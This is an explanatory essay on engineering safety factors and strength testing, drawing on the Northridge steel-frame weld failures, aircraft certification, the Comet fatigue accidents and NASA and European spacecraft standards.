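In the early frames, nearly every joint between a beam and a column helped resist earthquakes, so each beam could be fairly small. As labour became more expensive, engineers saved money by making only a few joints rigid and using much larger beams there. By 1994, even two- and three-storey buildings could need beams 36 or 40 inches deep, according to Roeder's FEMA report, *State of the Art Report on Connection Performance*. No test programme before the earthquake had used a beam deeper than 24 inches or heavier than 76 pounds per foot. Many of the joints that broke had beams 30 or 36 inches deep, weighing up to 300 pounds per foot.

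The code approved the joint as a type, so engineers could use it in sizes that researchers had not tested. Personal computers, which spread through design offices in the 1980s, made it easier to trim a frame until it only just met the code. The software checked beams and columns but not the joints between them. FEMA describes the result as "optimized for code compliance, but not necessarily for performance".

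### What inspectors found

Early reports suggested that steel frames had suffered little damage in the Northridge earthquake, but reports of serious cracking emerged several weeks later. Many of the damaged buildings were not leaning, and their walls and ceilings looked normal. Inspectors had to remove the finishes and then the fireproofing around the steel to see a joint.

FEMA's database covers 185 inspected buildings of this type, of which roughly 90 had damaged joints. The damaged buildings ranged from one storey to 26, and some were still under construction. At least one owner demolished a building because repairing it was impractical.

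The cracks usually started at the weld between the beam's bottom flange and the column. Some stayed in the weld, while others ran into the column and, in a few cases, right across it. Some joints cracked before the frame had yielded at all.

Roeder counted only visible cracks and reports them in about 32% of the frames inspected. The share was highest, at about 50%, for frames designed after 1990 under the most recent version of the code. It was 24.5% for frames designed before 1980. For frames designed before 1975, it was only about 3% if one badly damaged building is left out.

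Earlier earthquakes could have revealed the problem, but few modern frames of this type had been through a strong one. After the 1971 San Fernando earthquake, builders repaired brittle fractures in two unfinished frames, but nobody thoroughly inspected the completed ones. At least five buildings had damaged joints after the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake, but inspectors found most of that damage only after Northridge. Concrete and masonry buildings had more visible damage in these earthquakes, so engineers took the lack of reported damage to steel frames as evidence that steel frames performed well.

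### Why the welds broke

A deeper beam is much stronger but can't bend as far before its steel tears. When a beam bends, one flange stretches and the other shortens. Suppose each flange can change length by an average of 2% over the 12 inches next to the column, or 0.24 inches, before tearing. The angle of bend is the difference between the two flanges, 0.48 inches, divided by the depth of the beam. That gives 0.027 radians for an 18-inch beam but only 0.013 for a 36-inch beam. The inspections fit this pattern. Roeder reports no cracks in the steel of the beams or columns where beams were less than 21 inches deep, compared with cracks in about 18.5% of frames with beams of 30 inches or more.

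In the late 1960s, builders began switching to a faster welding process in which a machine fed the wire continuously. In one manufacturer's comparison, it halved the cost of a common type of weld. The most popular wire had no minimum requirement for toughness, a metal's resistance to crack growth. A weld made with it could be strong in an ordinary pull test and still snap if it contained a flaw.

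Workers placed a steel strip, called a backing bar, under each flange weld to hold the molten metal, and usually left it there, as the welding code allowed. The gap beside the bar acted like a small crack, and the bar hid defects at the bottom of the weld. These defects were common at the lower flange, where the beam's web blocked the welder, who had to stop and restart there. Ultrasonic inspection was also unreliable at that spot.

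Steel that stretches in one direction has to contract in the others. At the centre of a thick flange weld, the surrounding metal prevents this contraction. This restraint stops the steel from yielding easily, so the stress keeps rising until a flaw starts to open.

Tests had shown that panel zones could carry more load than the code assumed, and in 1988 the code raised their rated strength. This in effect removed a margin hidden in the formula. Designers could then use thinner panel zones, which distorted more and put a kink in the column right beside the weld. It is less clear how much this contributed to the damage. Roeder's review of more than a hundred tests found the best ductility where the beam yielded slightly before the panel zone, and worse results when the panel zone was either very weak or very strong.

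The usual grade of beam steel had a specified minimum yield stress of 36,000 pounds per square inch (psi). Its actual yield stress averaged around 40,000 psi at the time of the early tests. By 1994 it was often above 50,000 psi, partly because mills had switched to recycled scrap containing other metals that made the steel stronger.

Stronger beam steel reduced the safety margin in these joints, although in most calculations it adds margin. The beam was supposed to act like a fuse, yielding before the force on the weld became too high. Suppose a flawed weld breaks when the stress in the flange reaches 45,000 psi. A beam that yields at 40,000 psi starts to bend before then and absorbs some energy, but one that yields at 50,000 psi is still rigid when the weld breaks. Later tests at Berkeley support this explanation. Two joints whose beams yielded at about 60,000 psi averaged a plastic rotation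 of 0.006 radians, while a joint of the same design with 40,000 psi steel reached 0.011. Both results were poor, so weaker steel alone would not have fixed the joint.

A larger safety factor on the earthquake force might not have helped either. The frame would have had to bend less, but designers would have met the higher requirement with bigger beams, which made the joints less ductile.

### Testing joints at full size

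Later in 1994 an emergency change to the Uniform Building Code required new moment-frame joint designs to undergo cyclic tests, which bend a joint back and forth. Three Californian engineering and research organisations formed the SAC Joint Venture to find a lasting solution, and FEMA provided most of the money. The SAC Steel Project ran more than 120 full-scale tests in its second phase alone. Its results appeared in 2000 as a set of reports. FEMA-350 covers new buildings, FEMA-351 existing ones, FEMA-352 inspection and repair after an earthquake, and FEMA-353 the quality of materials and welding. The six volumes of FEMA-355 contain the supporting evidence.

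One series of SAC tests asked whether better welding alone would fix the old joint. The researchers used a tougher weld metal and removed the backing bar from the bottom flange. Roeder gives these results:

| Beam depth | Weld metal | Joints tested | Plastic rotation at fracture (radians) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 inches | Old type | 2 | 0 |
| 24 inches | Tougher type | 2 | 0.016 to 0.017 |
| 30 inches | Tougher type | 6 | 0.006 to 0.018 |
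| 36 inches | Tougher type | 2 | 0.009 to 0.017 |

The improved flange welds did not fracture, but the beam flange usually did, near a hole that workers cut in the web to make room for welding. This happened at a rotation still below 0.02 radians.

*Recommended Seismic Design Criteria for New Steel Moment-Frame Buildings* (FEMA-350), by Hamburger, Hooper and colleagues, therefore replaced the old joint with a list of alternatives. In one of them, the reduced beam section, fabricators cut curved pieces out of the beam's flanges a short distance from the column. Removing this steel makes the design safer because the beam yields at the cut section, which limits the force that can reach the weld.

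The current rule is in the 2022 edition of AISC 341, the American Institute of Steel Construction's seismic standard. For the most ductile class of moment frame, at least two cyclic tests must show that the joint can reach a storey drift angle of 0.04 radians and still carry at least 80% of the beam's full bending strength. In a storey four metres high, one floor would move 16 centimetres sideways relative to the next. Some of this movement is elastic, so the permanent rotation is nearer 0.03 radians.

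The standard also limits extrapolation. A test beam must be at least 90% as deep as the beam in the building and at least 75% as heavy per foot. The half-size joints for the San Francisco tower would not qualify. Designers can avoid running their own tests by choosing a joint from a companion standard, AISC 358, but only within that standard's size limits.

Two passes in two tests are weak statistical evidence, because the failure rate could still be as high as 78% at 95% confidence. The rule therefore depends heavily on the real joints closely matching the tested ones in size, steel and welding.

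### Why no building collapsed

None of the welded moment frames collapsed at Northridge, and according to FEMA's history, only a few lost significant resistance to sideways forces. The code therefore met its basic aim, which was to prevent collapse while accepting some damage.

The ductility that justified the reduced design forces cannot explain this, because the cracked joints lacked it. Part of the explanation is that a cracked joint could still resist some bending through its bolted web and remaining flange. In one laboratory test, a joint kept 25% to 40% of its bending strength after both flanges had fractured. Most joints also survived and could take over load from the broken ones. This is the robustness described earlier, although designers had been reducing it for years by making fewer joints rigid.

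Older buildings had more of this reserve. Roeder attributes their good record largely to their many rigid joints and to the uncounted strength of masonry walls and concrete fireproofing, which newer frames mostly lacked.

Northridge showed that the frames could survive many broken welds in moderate shaking, but that defends the code less well as a guide to the next earthquake. Relatively few of these buildings stood where the shaking was strongest, and those that did were often extensively damaged. Some joints broke in shaking milder than the code required engineers to design for. Northridge did not show how the frames would behave in the severe earthquake for which the code had assumed they could bend.

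## Airliners: what a safety factor of 1.5 is worth without a test

Airliners have a smaller safety margin than most buildings. The US federal rule for large aircraft, Part 25.303, requires designers to multiply the limit load, the largest load they expect in service, by 1.5. The structure must withstand the result, called the ultimate load, without breaking. By comparison, the average steel beam in the British building surveys had about 2.6 times the strength its assumed load required.

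Spare strength is expensive in an aircraft because every flight has to lift the extra metal. But manufacturers build many copies of one design, so they can spend far more on testing than the owner of a single building could. They break small parts in the laboratory and load a complete airframe before the model carries passengers. Researchers have tried to estimate how much of the resulting safety comes from the safety factor and how much from the tests.

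### How 1.5 became the rule

Engineers express the load in a manoeuvre as a multiple of the aircraft's weight, or g. In the 1920s American military aircraft had to withstand a set number of g before breaking, and engineers assumed that pilots would rarely use more than half of it. *Factor of Safety* (Muller and Schmid, 1978), a history of US Air Force practice, describes this supposed factor of 2 as an opinion based on limited flight data. In 1924 the test pilot James Doolittle reached 7.8 g in a fighter designed for 8.5, which left a factor of only 1.09.

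The Army Air Corps first required a factor of 1.5 in 1930, for the loads on an aircraft's tail. Around that time, engineers measured the tail loads on a PW-9 fighter in flight and found that they reached two-thirds of the design values. One report, based on the assumption that the factor should be 2, concluded that the design loads were too low. Another cited the same measurements as evidence that aircraft were flying with a factor of 1.5, and found no problem.

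In March 1934 the Air Corps made a safety factor of 1.5 a general requirement. Aircraft were already flying at two-thirds of their design loads or more without damage, and a factor of 2 would have forced pilots to fly them more gently. A fighter that could withstand 12 g could fly up to 8 g with a factor of 1.5, but only up to 6 g with a factor of 2. Engineers also considered designing for the highest loads recorded in flight, which would have required an ultimate load of 15.75 g, but decided this would make aircraft too heavy.

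The Air Corps adopted a factor of 1.5 for tails before it began using 24ST, the aluminium alloy often said to be the source of the number because it breaks at about 1.5 times the stress at which it yields. The usual aluminium alloy of the time would have given a factor of 1.7. Modlin and Zipay (2014), in *The 1.5 & 1.4 Ultimate Factors of Safety for Aircraft & Spacecraft*, acknowledge that nobody could justify 1.5 statistically in the 1930s. The case for it was that aircraft with roughly that margin were flying safely, which is also how the American building code got its target reliability.

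### What the factor is supposed to cover

Zipay, Modlin and Larsen, in *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, draw on their careers as NASA structural engineers to argue that many of their colleagues expect too much of the factor. In their view it covers three things:

- loads that accidentally exceed the limit load in service
- bending and twisting above limit load that could endanger the structure
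- parts that are within manufacturing tolerance but thinner than the stress analysis assumed

They say the safety factor of 1.5 does not cover errors in the analysis, poor design, variation in material strength or manufacturing mistakes such as misdrilled holes. Each needs its own safeguard. For example, engineers allow for weak material by using a conservative strength in their calculations, and inspectors are supposed to catch misdrilled holes.

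Airliners sometimes exceed their limit loads. In 1966 a Boeing 707 broke up over Gotemba, Japan, when it met a gust far stronger than its designers had allowed for. In 1985 a Boeing 747 fell about 30,000 feet over the Pacific in less than two and a half minutes, and the people on board felt as much as 5 g before the captain recovered control. US rules require an airliner of that size to withstand a manoeuvre of 2.5 g as its limit load, so the factor of 1.5 accounts for only 3.75 g. The aircraft must have had other reserves. It may have been lighter than its designers assumed, for instance, or its metal may have been stronger.

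Hansson's broader list of what safety factors compensate for includes imperfect theory, human error and unknown failure mechanisms. The history supports this view. According to Muller and Schmid, the second PW-9 report described the 50% margin as an allowance for imperfect materials, "approximations of analysis" and poor knowledge of loads. In 1939 an Air Corps official seriously considered lowering the factor, but took no action after hearing that it was tied to many uncertainties, including fatigue, inaccurate stress analysis and variations in metal thickness.

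Zipay and colleagues argue that the 1.5 factor cannot be meant to cover modelling errors because it is older than computer models. This is a weak argument, since engineers also made errors with slide rules. The aircraft whose safe record justified 1.5 must have contained some of those errors, along with weak material and bad workmanship.

Hansson and Zipay and colleagues disagree less than their lists suggest. Zipay and colleagues accept that spare strength can save an aircraft that was built incorrectly, but they call this "merely a serendipitous occurrence". Hansson describes what the reserve can do, which is more than Zipay and colleagues think engineers may count on. The difference matters because strength that makes up for an error can't also cover a higher load. If the real stress in a wing is 25% higher than an analyst calculated, the wing will break at 1.5 divided by 1.25, or 1.2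 times the limit load. A gust of 1.3 times the limit load, which the factor should have covered, will then destroy it.

Zipay and colleagues therefore give the better rule for someone approving an analysis, and Hansson gives the better explanation of why aircraft with mistakes in them have survived. They still differ over whether the factor protects against unknown mechanisms, which depends on the mechanism. If an unknown weakness makes a part break at 1.3 times the limit load instead of 1.5, the factor protects the aircraft on any ordinary flight. But if the weakness lets a crack grow under everyday loads, the part can eventually break without an overload.

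### Putting numbers on each safeguard

A group led by Erdem Acar and Raphael Haftka at the University of Florida modelled how much each safeguard contributes to safety. They simulated a small piece of aircraft structure under a steady load. The model included designers' errors in calculating loads and stresses, and variation in the size and strength of the finished parts.

*Structural Safety Measures for Airplanes* (Acar, Kale and colleagues, 2006) reports that a structure with a safety factor of 1.5 and no other safeguard has between a 1 in 1,000 and a 1 in 100 chance of failing. *Effects of Error, Variability, Testing and Safety Factors on Aircraft Safety* (Acar, Kale and Haftka) reports that adding conservative material values and certification tests may reduce this to about 1 in 10 million. On these figures, a structure with the safety factor alone is at least 10,000 times more likely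 to fail than one with all three safeguards.

Engineers set a conservative strength for a material by breaking many small samples, called coupons. They choose a B-basis value, which is a strength they are 95% confident at least 90% of the material will exceed. If strength varies by 10% around its average, the B-basis value from 100 coupons is about 16% below the average. A part designed using this value and a load factor of 1.5 therefore has an average reserve of nearly 1.8.

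Acar and colleagues put the actual rate of structural failure in transport aircraft at around one in 100 million flights. They suggest that real aircraft are safer than the model predicts because it left out cautious load requirements and redundant structure. But the comparison depends on the period the model's figure covers. An aircraft that makes 50,000 flights at the recorded rate has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of structural failure during its life, which is much higher than the model's one in ten million.

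### Why testing beats a larger factor

*Effects of Structural Tests on Aircraft Safety*, by Acar, Haftka and Kim, separates errors shared by every aircraft of a model from variability between individual aircraft. Certification tests mainly detect errors. If a miscalculation leaves every aircraft 20% too weak, the test aircraft is too weak as well and will probably break. If the design is sound but one aircraft in 100 contains a bad part, the test aircraft is probably one of the other 99, and it will pass.

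Tests also help most when safety factors are low, because a moderate error can then make a design dangerous. Rejecting that design prevents failures in service. If the factor is high, most designs that contain errors would have been safe anyway.

Acar, Kale and Haftka compared the safeguards in *Comparing Effectiveness of Measures That Improve Aircraft Structural Safety* (2007). They found that reducing errors improved safety more than certification testing did, and that testing improved it more than an extra safety factor did. In his dissertation, *Aircraft Structural Safety*, Acar finds that certification testing "cannot compete with even a small reduction in errors".

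The reliability index shows why reducing error is so effective. In the earlier example for buildings, a capacity of 1.5 times the demand gave an index of 2 and a failure probability of 0.023. Suppose the standard deviation of 0.2 in that example comes from calculation errors and the 0.15 from variation between copies. If better analysis halves the errors to 0.1, the combined standard deviation falls from 0.25 to 0.18, the index rises to about 2.8 and the probability drops to 0.003. To get the same result from strength alone, the designer would have to raise the factor from 1.5 to about 1.7, which would make every aircraft heavier.

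A test adds no weight to a design that passes, but it rejects only designs whose errors use up their whole reserve. More accurate analysis reduces errors of every size in every load case the analyst calculates, while a test covers only the loads applied.

In the group's examples, more consistent materials and manufacturing helped even more than reducing errors. But that ranking depends on the assumed size of the errors, and the researchers rarely had data on that. The 2007 paper also reports that the estimated probability of failure becomes more uncertain as safeguards make it smaller. The estimate of one in ten million is therefore much less reliable than the estimate of 0.01 to 0.001 for the safety factor alone.

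### Simulating an error that nobody expected

In Acar's model, designers make errors only within a known range. *Contribution of Building-Block Test to Discover Unexpected Failure Modes*, by Matsumura, Haftka and Kim, extends the model to include unexpected failure modes, which it represents as errors larger than the designer thought possible.

In the paper's opening example, a designer calculates a stress of 80 and believes this is within 10% of the true value, which is actually 100. The material breaks at an average stress of 115, with a standard deviation of 9%, and the stress varies by 5% between copies. The designer would expect a failure probability of about 0.002, but the unexpected error raises it to about 0.10, more than 50 times as high. (The paper's figure gives 0.03 and 0.25, which do not match the distributions it describes.)

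In the main simulation, 1,000 designers each design the same structure with a load factor of 1.4 and B-basis material values. Most make errors of up to 10%, but 100 of them also calculate a stress 25% below the true one. The researchers assumed this rate of one design in ten because engineers at Boeing and Airbus had told them that roughly one structural element in 100 has an unexpected failure mode, and an aircraft has many elements.

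Each design then goes through two stages of testing. An element test loads three copies of one part, such as a joint or a stiffened panel, until they break, and the weakest copy has to reach the ultimate load. A test of the assembled structure then applies the ultimate load once. The average chance of failure over an aircraft's lifetime changed as follows:

| Group of designs | Number of designs | Number with the unexpected error | Average chance of failure |
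|---|---|---|---|
| All designs before testing | 1,000 | 100 | 1 in 170,000 |
| Only those with the unexpected error | 100 | 100 | 1 in 17,000 |
| Only those without it | 900 | 0 | 1 in 7 million |
| Passed the element test | 640 | 2 | 1 in 14 million |
| Passed both tests | 609 | 1 | 1 in 13 million |

The element test caught 98 of the 100 bad designs because it required the part to carry the full ultimate load, which used up the safety factor. The only remaining reserve was the conservative material value, which made an average specimen about 1.19 times as strong as required. A 25% error reduced that to 0.89, so an average specimen broke before it reached the required load. In service, the same part would have held up to about 1.24 times the limit load, and it would usually have passed a test that stopped at the limit load. The safety factor therefore protected passengers from the designer's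 mistake, as Hansson's account suggests, but it would also have hidden the mistake until an aircraft met an unusually high load.

The element test was so severe that it also rejected 262 of the 900 designs without the unexpected error (29%). The simulation discarded these designs, but a manufacturer would have to redesign the parts, probably with more material.

The researchers then varied the size of the unexpected error. With an error of 10%, many of the affected designs passed the tests, but their chance of failure was already very low. With an error of 30%, the chance of failure before testing was around 1 in 10,000, and the tests caught all or nearly all of the bad designs.

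These results show that tests to ultimate load are good at finding a large error in the stress that the test produces. The results are weaker evidence about unexpected failure modes in general, because the simulation assumes that the laboratory reproduces flight loads perfectly and that no part fails because of how it interacts with its neighbours. The second assumption also explains why the test of the assembled structure found so little. In a real aircraft, such interactions are one of the main reasons to test the whole structure.

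### The Comet: passing the strength test and failing in service

In 1954, two de Havilland Comets broke apart in the air. The Comet was the first jet airliner in service. The two cabins had cracked from fatigue after 1,286 and 903 flights, starting at windows for radio antennas. *AE1102 Structures Slides 11*, a set of teaching slides from the Dutch university TU Delft, reports that the manufacturer had tested a full-size fuselage for fatigue and seen no cracks until about 16,000 flights.

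To save money, the manufacturer had already used the fatigue-test fuselage for a strength test at twice the normal cabin pressure. The high pressure permanently stretched the metal where stress was greatest. When the pressure came off, the surrounding metal squeezed those spots, making it harder for cracks to start there. The strength test had therefore made the test fuselage more resistant to fatigue than the ones carrying passengers.

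The Comet had a safety factor of at least 2 against bursting under a single load, yet it burst at normal pressure. A safety factor on the fatigue test would have needed to be very large to help. Even a factor of ten would have reduced the 16,000 flights to 1,600, which is more than either of the aircraft that burst had made.

Later designers used separate margins for fatigue. In one approach, the operator retires an aircraft at the end of its "safe life", which TU Delft's *Safety Philosophies* (2018) defines as the period in which the aircraft is unlikely to fall below its design strength. US military designers applied a factor of 4 to flying time, so a fighter meant to fly for 3,000 hours needed a design life of 12,000. Damage tolerance, which Muller and Schmid describe as the newer Air Force approach, assumes the structure already contains undetected flaws. The designer must show that cracks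 will grow slowly, or that other parts can carry the load if one breaks.

Both approaches depend on somebody first recognising fatigue as a danger, and even then fatigue can take an unfamiliar form. Matsumura and colleagues give the example of a 1988 Aloha Airlines accident, which showed how dangerous many small cracks in the same area could be. A strength test can also miss corrosion and flutter, since both can occur without a load above the limit.

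### How much weight can replace a test

The US Air Force normally let pilots fly a new model to only 80% of certain design manoeuvre loads until engineers had tested an airframe on the ground to ultimate load. For experimental aircraft, where a full test programme would cost too much, it allowed flight to 100% if the designers used a safety factor of 1.875 instead of 1.5. The larger factor is 1.5 divided by 0.8, so it gave the same margin as the 80% restriction.

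Even with the larger factor, engineers had to load the actual aircraft to 110% of its limit load on the ground and measure the stresses at critical points, then check them again in flight.

In one fighter design, raising the safety factor from 1.5 to 1.875 increased structural weight by 6.6%, from 5,095 to 5,433 pounds, and total take-off weight by 2.2%. The F-16 prototype also had 6.6% more structural weight. The 25% increase in the factor added so little weight partly because strength determines the size of only some parts. In a typical fighter wing of the time, the skins that provided most of the bending strength made up about 40% of the weight, and much of the rest was flaps, actuators and seals.

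A safety factor probably adds more weight to an airliner than to a fighter. Each extra pound of structure needs more lift, fuel and engine power, which add further weight. Muller and Schmid estimate that one extra pound of structure adds about two pounds to the total weight of a fighter, but about five to a long-range aircraft. Estimates of the weight saved by a lower factor vary. Zipay and colleagues calculate that cutting the factor from 1.5 to 1.25 would reduce structural weight by about 10%, using a formula based on aluminium aircraft from 1930 to 1950. Muller and Schmid's figures for a 1970s fighter suggest about 4%.

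Using a factor of 1.875 avoids an expensive test but adds a few per cent to structural weight. The factor came from the 80% flight restriction, not from a comparison of tested and untested aircraft. It covers an overestimate of strength by up to a quarter without using any of the normal margin but, unlike a test, does not reveal the error. US military guidance now allows a factor of 1.875 or more to replace a strength test only case by case, for selected secondary parts and minor changes. Zipay and colleagues similarly reject the idea that a high factor alone can justify not testing a spacecraft.

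### Certification by analysis

Manufacturers do not have to test every part of every new model to ultimate load. Section 25.307 of the federal rules lets them rely on structural analysis if experience has shown the method to be reliable for that type of structure. A stretched version of an existing aluminium fuselage may qualify easily, but an unfamiliar structure needs tests.

Carbon-fibre composite structures need extensive testing. Feraboli reports in *Composite Materials Strength Determination Within the Current Certification Methodology for Aircraft Structures* that no theory can predict when damage will begin across the full range of composite structures and loads. Manufacturers of large airliners therefore certify the main structure of the wings and fuselage by what the industry calls "analysis supported by test evidence". They break thousands of small samples, called coupons, with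 different arrangements of fibres, then test larger and more complex pieces to check the calculations. Some secondary parts, such as fittings, can qualify by testing alone.

The analysis is also conservative in several ways. Engineers reduce the measured strength to allow for holes, heat, moisture and damage that inspectors might miss. The strength a designer is permitted to use is then a small fraction of the figure the material's manufacturer advertises. Designers also have to stay within the range that the coupons covered. They lay fibres in only four directions, and for parts with holes they have to keep close to an even mix of those directions.

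These restrictions make the calculations dependable but make new designs harder to introduce. Feraboli notes that a new material requires years of testing, so manufacturers often have difficulty changing materials from one aircraft to the next. A composite layout with fibres in unusual directions might be lighter, but the existing data could not show that it was safe.

Researchers are now trying to make such predictions with machine learning. *A Certifiable Machine Learning-Based Pipeline to Predict Fatigue Life of Aircraft Structures* (2025) applies it to fatigue, the failure mode that the Comet's tests missed. Faster and more accurate predictions could be worth more than extra metal, if Acar's ranking is right. But a model trained on existing aircraft would be least reliable for a structure unlike any of them, and Part 25.307 still requires a test for such structures.

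## Spacecraft: NASA's conditions for leaving out the strength test

An aircraft manufacturer can break one airframe in a test and then sell hundreds of the same design, but a space agency often builds only one spacecraft, so a second one made just for testing adds a lot to the cost. Some tests are also impossible on the ground. A 2021 standard from NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, which manages many science satellites, gives the example of hardware that cannot unfold under Earth's gravity. Goddard expects projects to document such gaps in testing and assess the risk.

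NASA's *Structural Design and Test Factors of Safety for Spaceflight Hardware* (NASA-STD-5001B, 2014) sets minimum safety factors for the agency's rockets and spacecraft. It also gives conditions for leaving out the strength test, so it deals directly with whether a larger margin can replace the test.

### Two tests and a calculation

Engineers usually test the strength of rockets and crewed spacecraft with a prototype test. They build a second structure identical to the one that will fly and load it to 1.4 times the limit load. The copy must not yield harmfully at the limit load or break at 1.4 times that load. Since it will never fly, it can bend permanently between those two loads. The design therefore needs a factor of 1.4 against breaking but only 1.0 against yielding.

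For other spacecraft and scientific instruments, NASA also accepts a protoflight test, in which engineers load the flight structure itself to 1.2 times the limit load and then inspect it. The factor against breaking stays at 1.4, but the factor against yielding rises to 1.25, because the structure still has to fly after the test. A part that yielded at the limit load would be bent out of shape by the test. With a factor of 1.25, the test stops about 4% short of the yield point.

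This protection can add weight. The steel rod in the earlier example yields at 250 newtons per square millimetre, breaks at 400 and has to carry 20 kilonewtons. It needs a cross-section of 80 square millimetres if engineers test a separate copy. Testing the rod that will fly saves the cost of the copy but raises the required cross-section to 100 square millimetres, which makes the rod 25% heavier.

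The two tests also catch different faults. Like an airliner's certification test, a prototype test can expose design errors but not a bad weld in the copy that flies, so NASA requires separate checks on the workmanship of the flight structure. A protoflight test can expose both kinds of fault, but only large ones. A structure designed with a factor of exactly 1.4 has to be more than 14% weaker than calculated before it breaks at 1.2. If it is 10% weaker, it passes and flies with a real factor of 1.26.

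Engineers can also rely on analysis alone, which gives them no chance to catch either kind of fault by loading the structure.

### When a project may skip the test

NASA allows this no-test option only for metal structures. Crew cabins, propellant tanks and the casings of solid rocket motors always need a pressure test. For other metal structures, the project must write and explain its own criteria, and NASA's designated technical authority must approve them.

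Projects that skip the strength test generally have to use larger safety factors. But NASA warns that increasing the factors "does not by itself justify" skipping it, and gives three examples of what might.

One is a simple structure whose loads engineers know well. NASA mentions statically determinate structures, in which the force in each part follows from the balance of forces alone. A three-legged stool is statically determinate because the position of the weight fixes the load on each leg, but a rigid four-legged table is not. If one of the table's legs is slightly short, a 100-kilogram weight at the centre puts 50 kilograms on each of two diagonally opposite legs, twice what a designer might assume. For the simple structure, engineers must also have analysed every critical load case and be confident about the size of every significant load.

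A project can also justify leaving out the test by showing that its structure is closely similar to one that has already passed. The two must be alike in overall shape, detail, build quality and critical loads, and the manufacturer must have kept the same control over its processes. The earlier test results must also have agreed well with the calculations. These conditions make NASA's use of precedent stricter than that of the Dee Bridge inspector, who passed the bridge because similar ones were standing. The welded joints that cracked at Northridge would have failed NASA's comparison because their beams were much larger than the tested ones.

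A project can also test only the parts that are hard to analyse and show that its model predicts the results. Past failures suggest that it is sensible to concentrate on these parts. *Reliability-Based Econometrics of Aerospace Structural Systems* (Thomas, 1974), a doctoral thesis at Georgia Tech, describes a 1955 study by Jablecki of strength tests on major aircraft components. Almost all the failures began at joints, fittings, cutouts or other places where load passes from one part to another. Testing such parts separately can still miss a problem in how they work together.

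All three justifications rest on evidence. For a simple structure, the evidence is well-established theory and known loads, and in the other two cases it comes from tests. This evidence limits how wrong the calculation is likely to be, which a safety factor cannot do. The limit matters because an error can be larger than the factor allows for. In the table example, a factor of 1.4 would not keep the overloaded legs from breaking, but a factor of 2 would just be enough because the load on a leg can only double. A bracket that resonates with a rocket's vibration may bear many times the load its designer calculated, and a factor of 2 may not be enough.

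### Using the same evidence twice

Projects sometimes want to use a safety factor below the minimum rather than omit the strength test. NASA allows the lower factor only with a written risk assessment and a waiver, and forbids later missions from using the waiver as a precedent.

An audit after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 shows why such a rule is useful. The accident investigators had told NASA to restore a safety factor of 1.4 for the rings that attached the shuttle's boosters to its fuel tank, after tests found that the metal was weaker than the design required. *White Paper on Factors of Safety* (Raju, Stadler and colleagues, 2012) reviews how several NASA projects applied their factors. Most met the standard value of 1.4, but some shuttle parts had lower requirements.

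Engineers often justified a lower factor by saying that the loads were well known. Raju and colleagues objected that knowing the loads well was already a condition for reducing the factor from 1.5 to 1.4, so it could not also justify going below 1.4. They also pointed out that the factor comes from historical data, not physics, and that engineers cannot simply extrapolate beyond those data. In past programs, the factor for general structure was 1.5 on Apollo, 1.36 on Gemini, 1.4 on the shuttle and 1.25 on the Viking missions to Mars.

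They did accept one reduction, to a factor of 1.25 for steady, predictable loads on the shuttle's external fuel tank. The project could support it with flight experience, manufacturing data and models that tests had confirmed. But they objected that NASA had made the change by rewriting the requirement, which hid the reasons from other projects.

Engineers avoided waivers altogether on the shuttle orbiter. When its loads grew, they strengthened the structure or restricted how it flew. In 1999, they found that Columbia's vertical tail had too little margin, so they changed the orbiter's ascent path to limit the load. They removed the restriction after flight data gave them a better estimate of the load.

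### Glass, composites and fabric

NASA's rules are stricter for composites than for metal. NASA normally requires a proof test, which applies a load somewhat above the limit load, on every composite structure that will fly, even if an identical copy has already survived 1.4 times the limit load. The strength of a composite structure can depend heavily on how well it was made, so a test on one copy is weaker evidence about the next than it would be for metal. Safety-critical composites also need a safety factor of 2.0 at joints, fittings and changes in thickness, where stresses are hard to calculate.

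Even a very large safety factor does not always replace a test. NASA requires a factor of 4.0 for straps and load-bearing fabrics whose failure could kill someone or destroy the vehicle. Engineers still have to load a prototype to 4.0 times the limit load, and they normally have to proof test each article that flies.

For some glass, however, a larger safety factor can replace the test. Glass always contains flaws, and moisture helps them grow into cracks under stress, so its strength depends on how long a load lasts. On robotic spacecraft, NASA requires a factor of 3.0 with a proof test. If the glass does not hold back pressure, engineers can skip the test by using a factor of 5.0.

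This narrow exception suits lenses and mirrors whose breakage would endanger nobody, but it does not cover ceramics or pressurised glass. Engineers also need approval for the strength they assume. One option is to assume a deliberately low 1,000 pounds per square inch for glass, in which case the factor of 5.0 is applied to an already conservative estimate.

NASA makes a similar exception for crew cabins when outside pressure exceeds inside pressure. The safety factor for this case is normally 1.5, or 2.0 if engineers rely on analysis alone. Every cabin must still pass a test at 1.5 times its maximum internal pressure, so even without a test for outside pressure, the structure is tested under a different load.

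### How large a factor is enough without a test?

NASA's standard gives no general safety factor for metal that isn't strength-tested. Raju and colleagues had recommended adding one after finding that NASA's centres followed different practices. They report that Goddard's 1996 guidance called for factors of 2.0 against yielding and 2.6 against breaking. On Swift, a Goddard satellite, engineers used only 1.6 and 2.0 for parts they checked by analysis alone.

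For the steel rod carrying 20 kilonewtons, these rules have the following effect:

| Method | Factor against yielding | Factor against breaking | Cross-section needed (mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test a separate copy | 1.0 | 1.4 | 80 |
| Test the flight rod | 1.25 | 1.4 | 100 |
| Analysis only, as on Swift | 1.6 | 2.0 | 128 |
| Analysis only, Goddard 1996 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 160 |

Yielding determines the rod's size in every row because this steel yields well before it breaks. Under Goddard's guidance, the untested rod is twice as heavy as one whose copy passed a test.

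Other engineers have proposed still larger factors for structures without a strength test. Thomas describes a scheme by Bouton, Trent and Chenoweth that based the factor on the reliability goal, the scatter in strength and the amount of testing. The factor ranged from 1.15, for a high-risk vehicle with consistent strength and tests of both loads and strength, to 4.0, for any structure without a strength test. Factors for metal structures checked only by analysis have ranged from 2.0 to 4.0, which suggests that engineers have no firm basis for a single number.

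European engineers split the safety factor into more parts. ECSS's *Structural factors of safety for spaceflight hardware*, a standard shared by the European Space Agency, national agencies and industry, adds a "model factor" for uncertainty in the mathematical model. It is typically 1.2 for a new satellite, and engineers can lower it to 1.0 as they show that the model agrees with test measurements, which reduces the design load by a sixth. For glass and ceramics verified by analysis alone, the developer and customer have to agree on a factor for each application. ECSS cites 5.0 from a NASA document as an example for unpressurised parts.

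For rockets, ECSS adds another factor to cover untested areas and poor knowledge of how the structure might fail. Raju and colleagues, however, say that a safety factor is not meant to cover a limited understanding of failure modes. ECSS narrows this difference by requiring engineers to justify the extra factor's value from past practice, analysis or experiments. It also says that its safety factors do not cover "a lack of engineering effort".

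### How much the extra strength weighs

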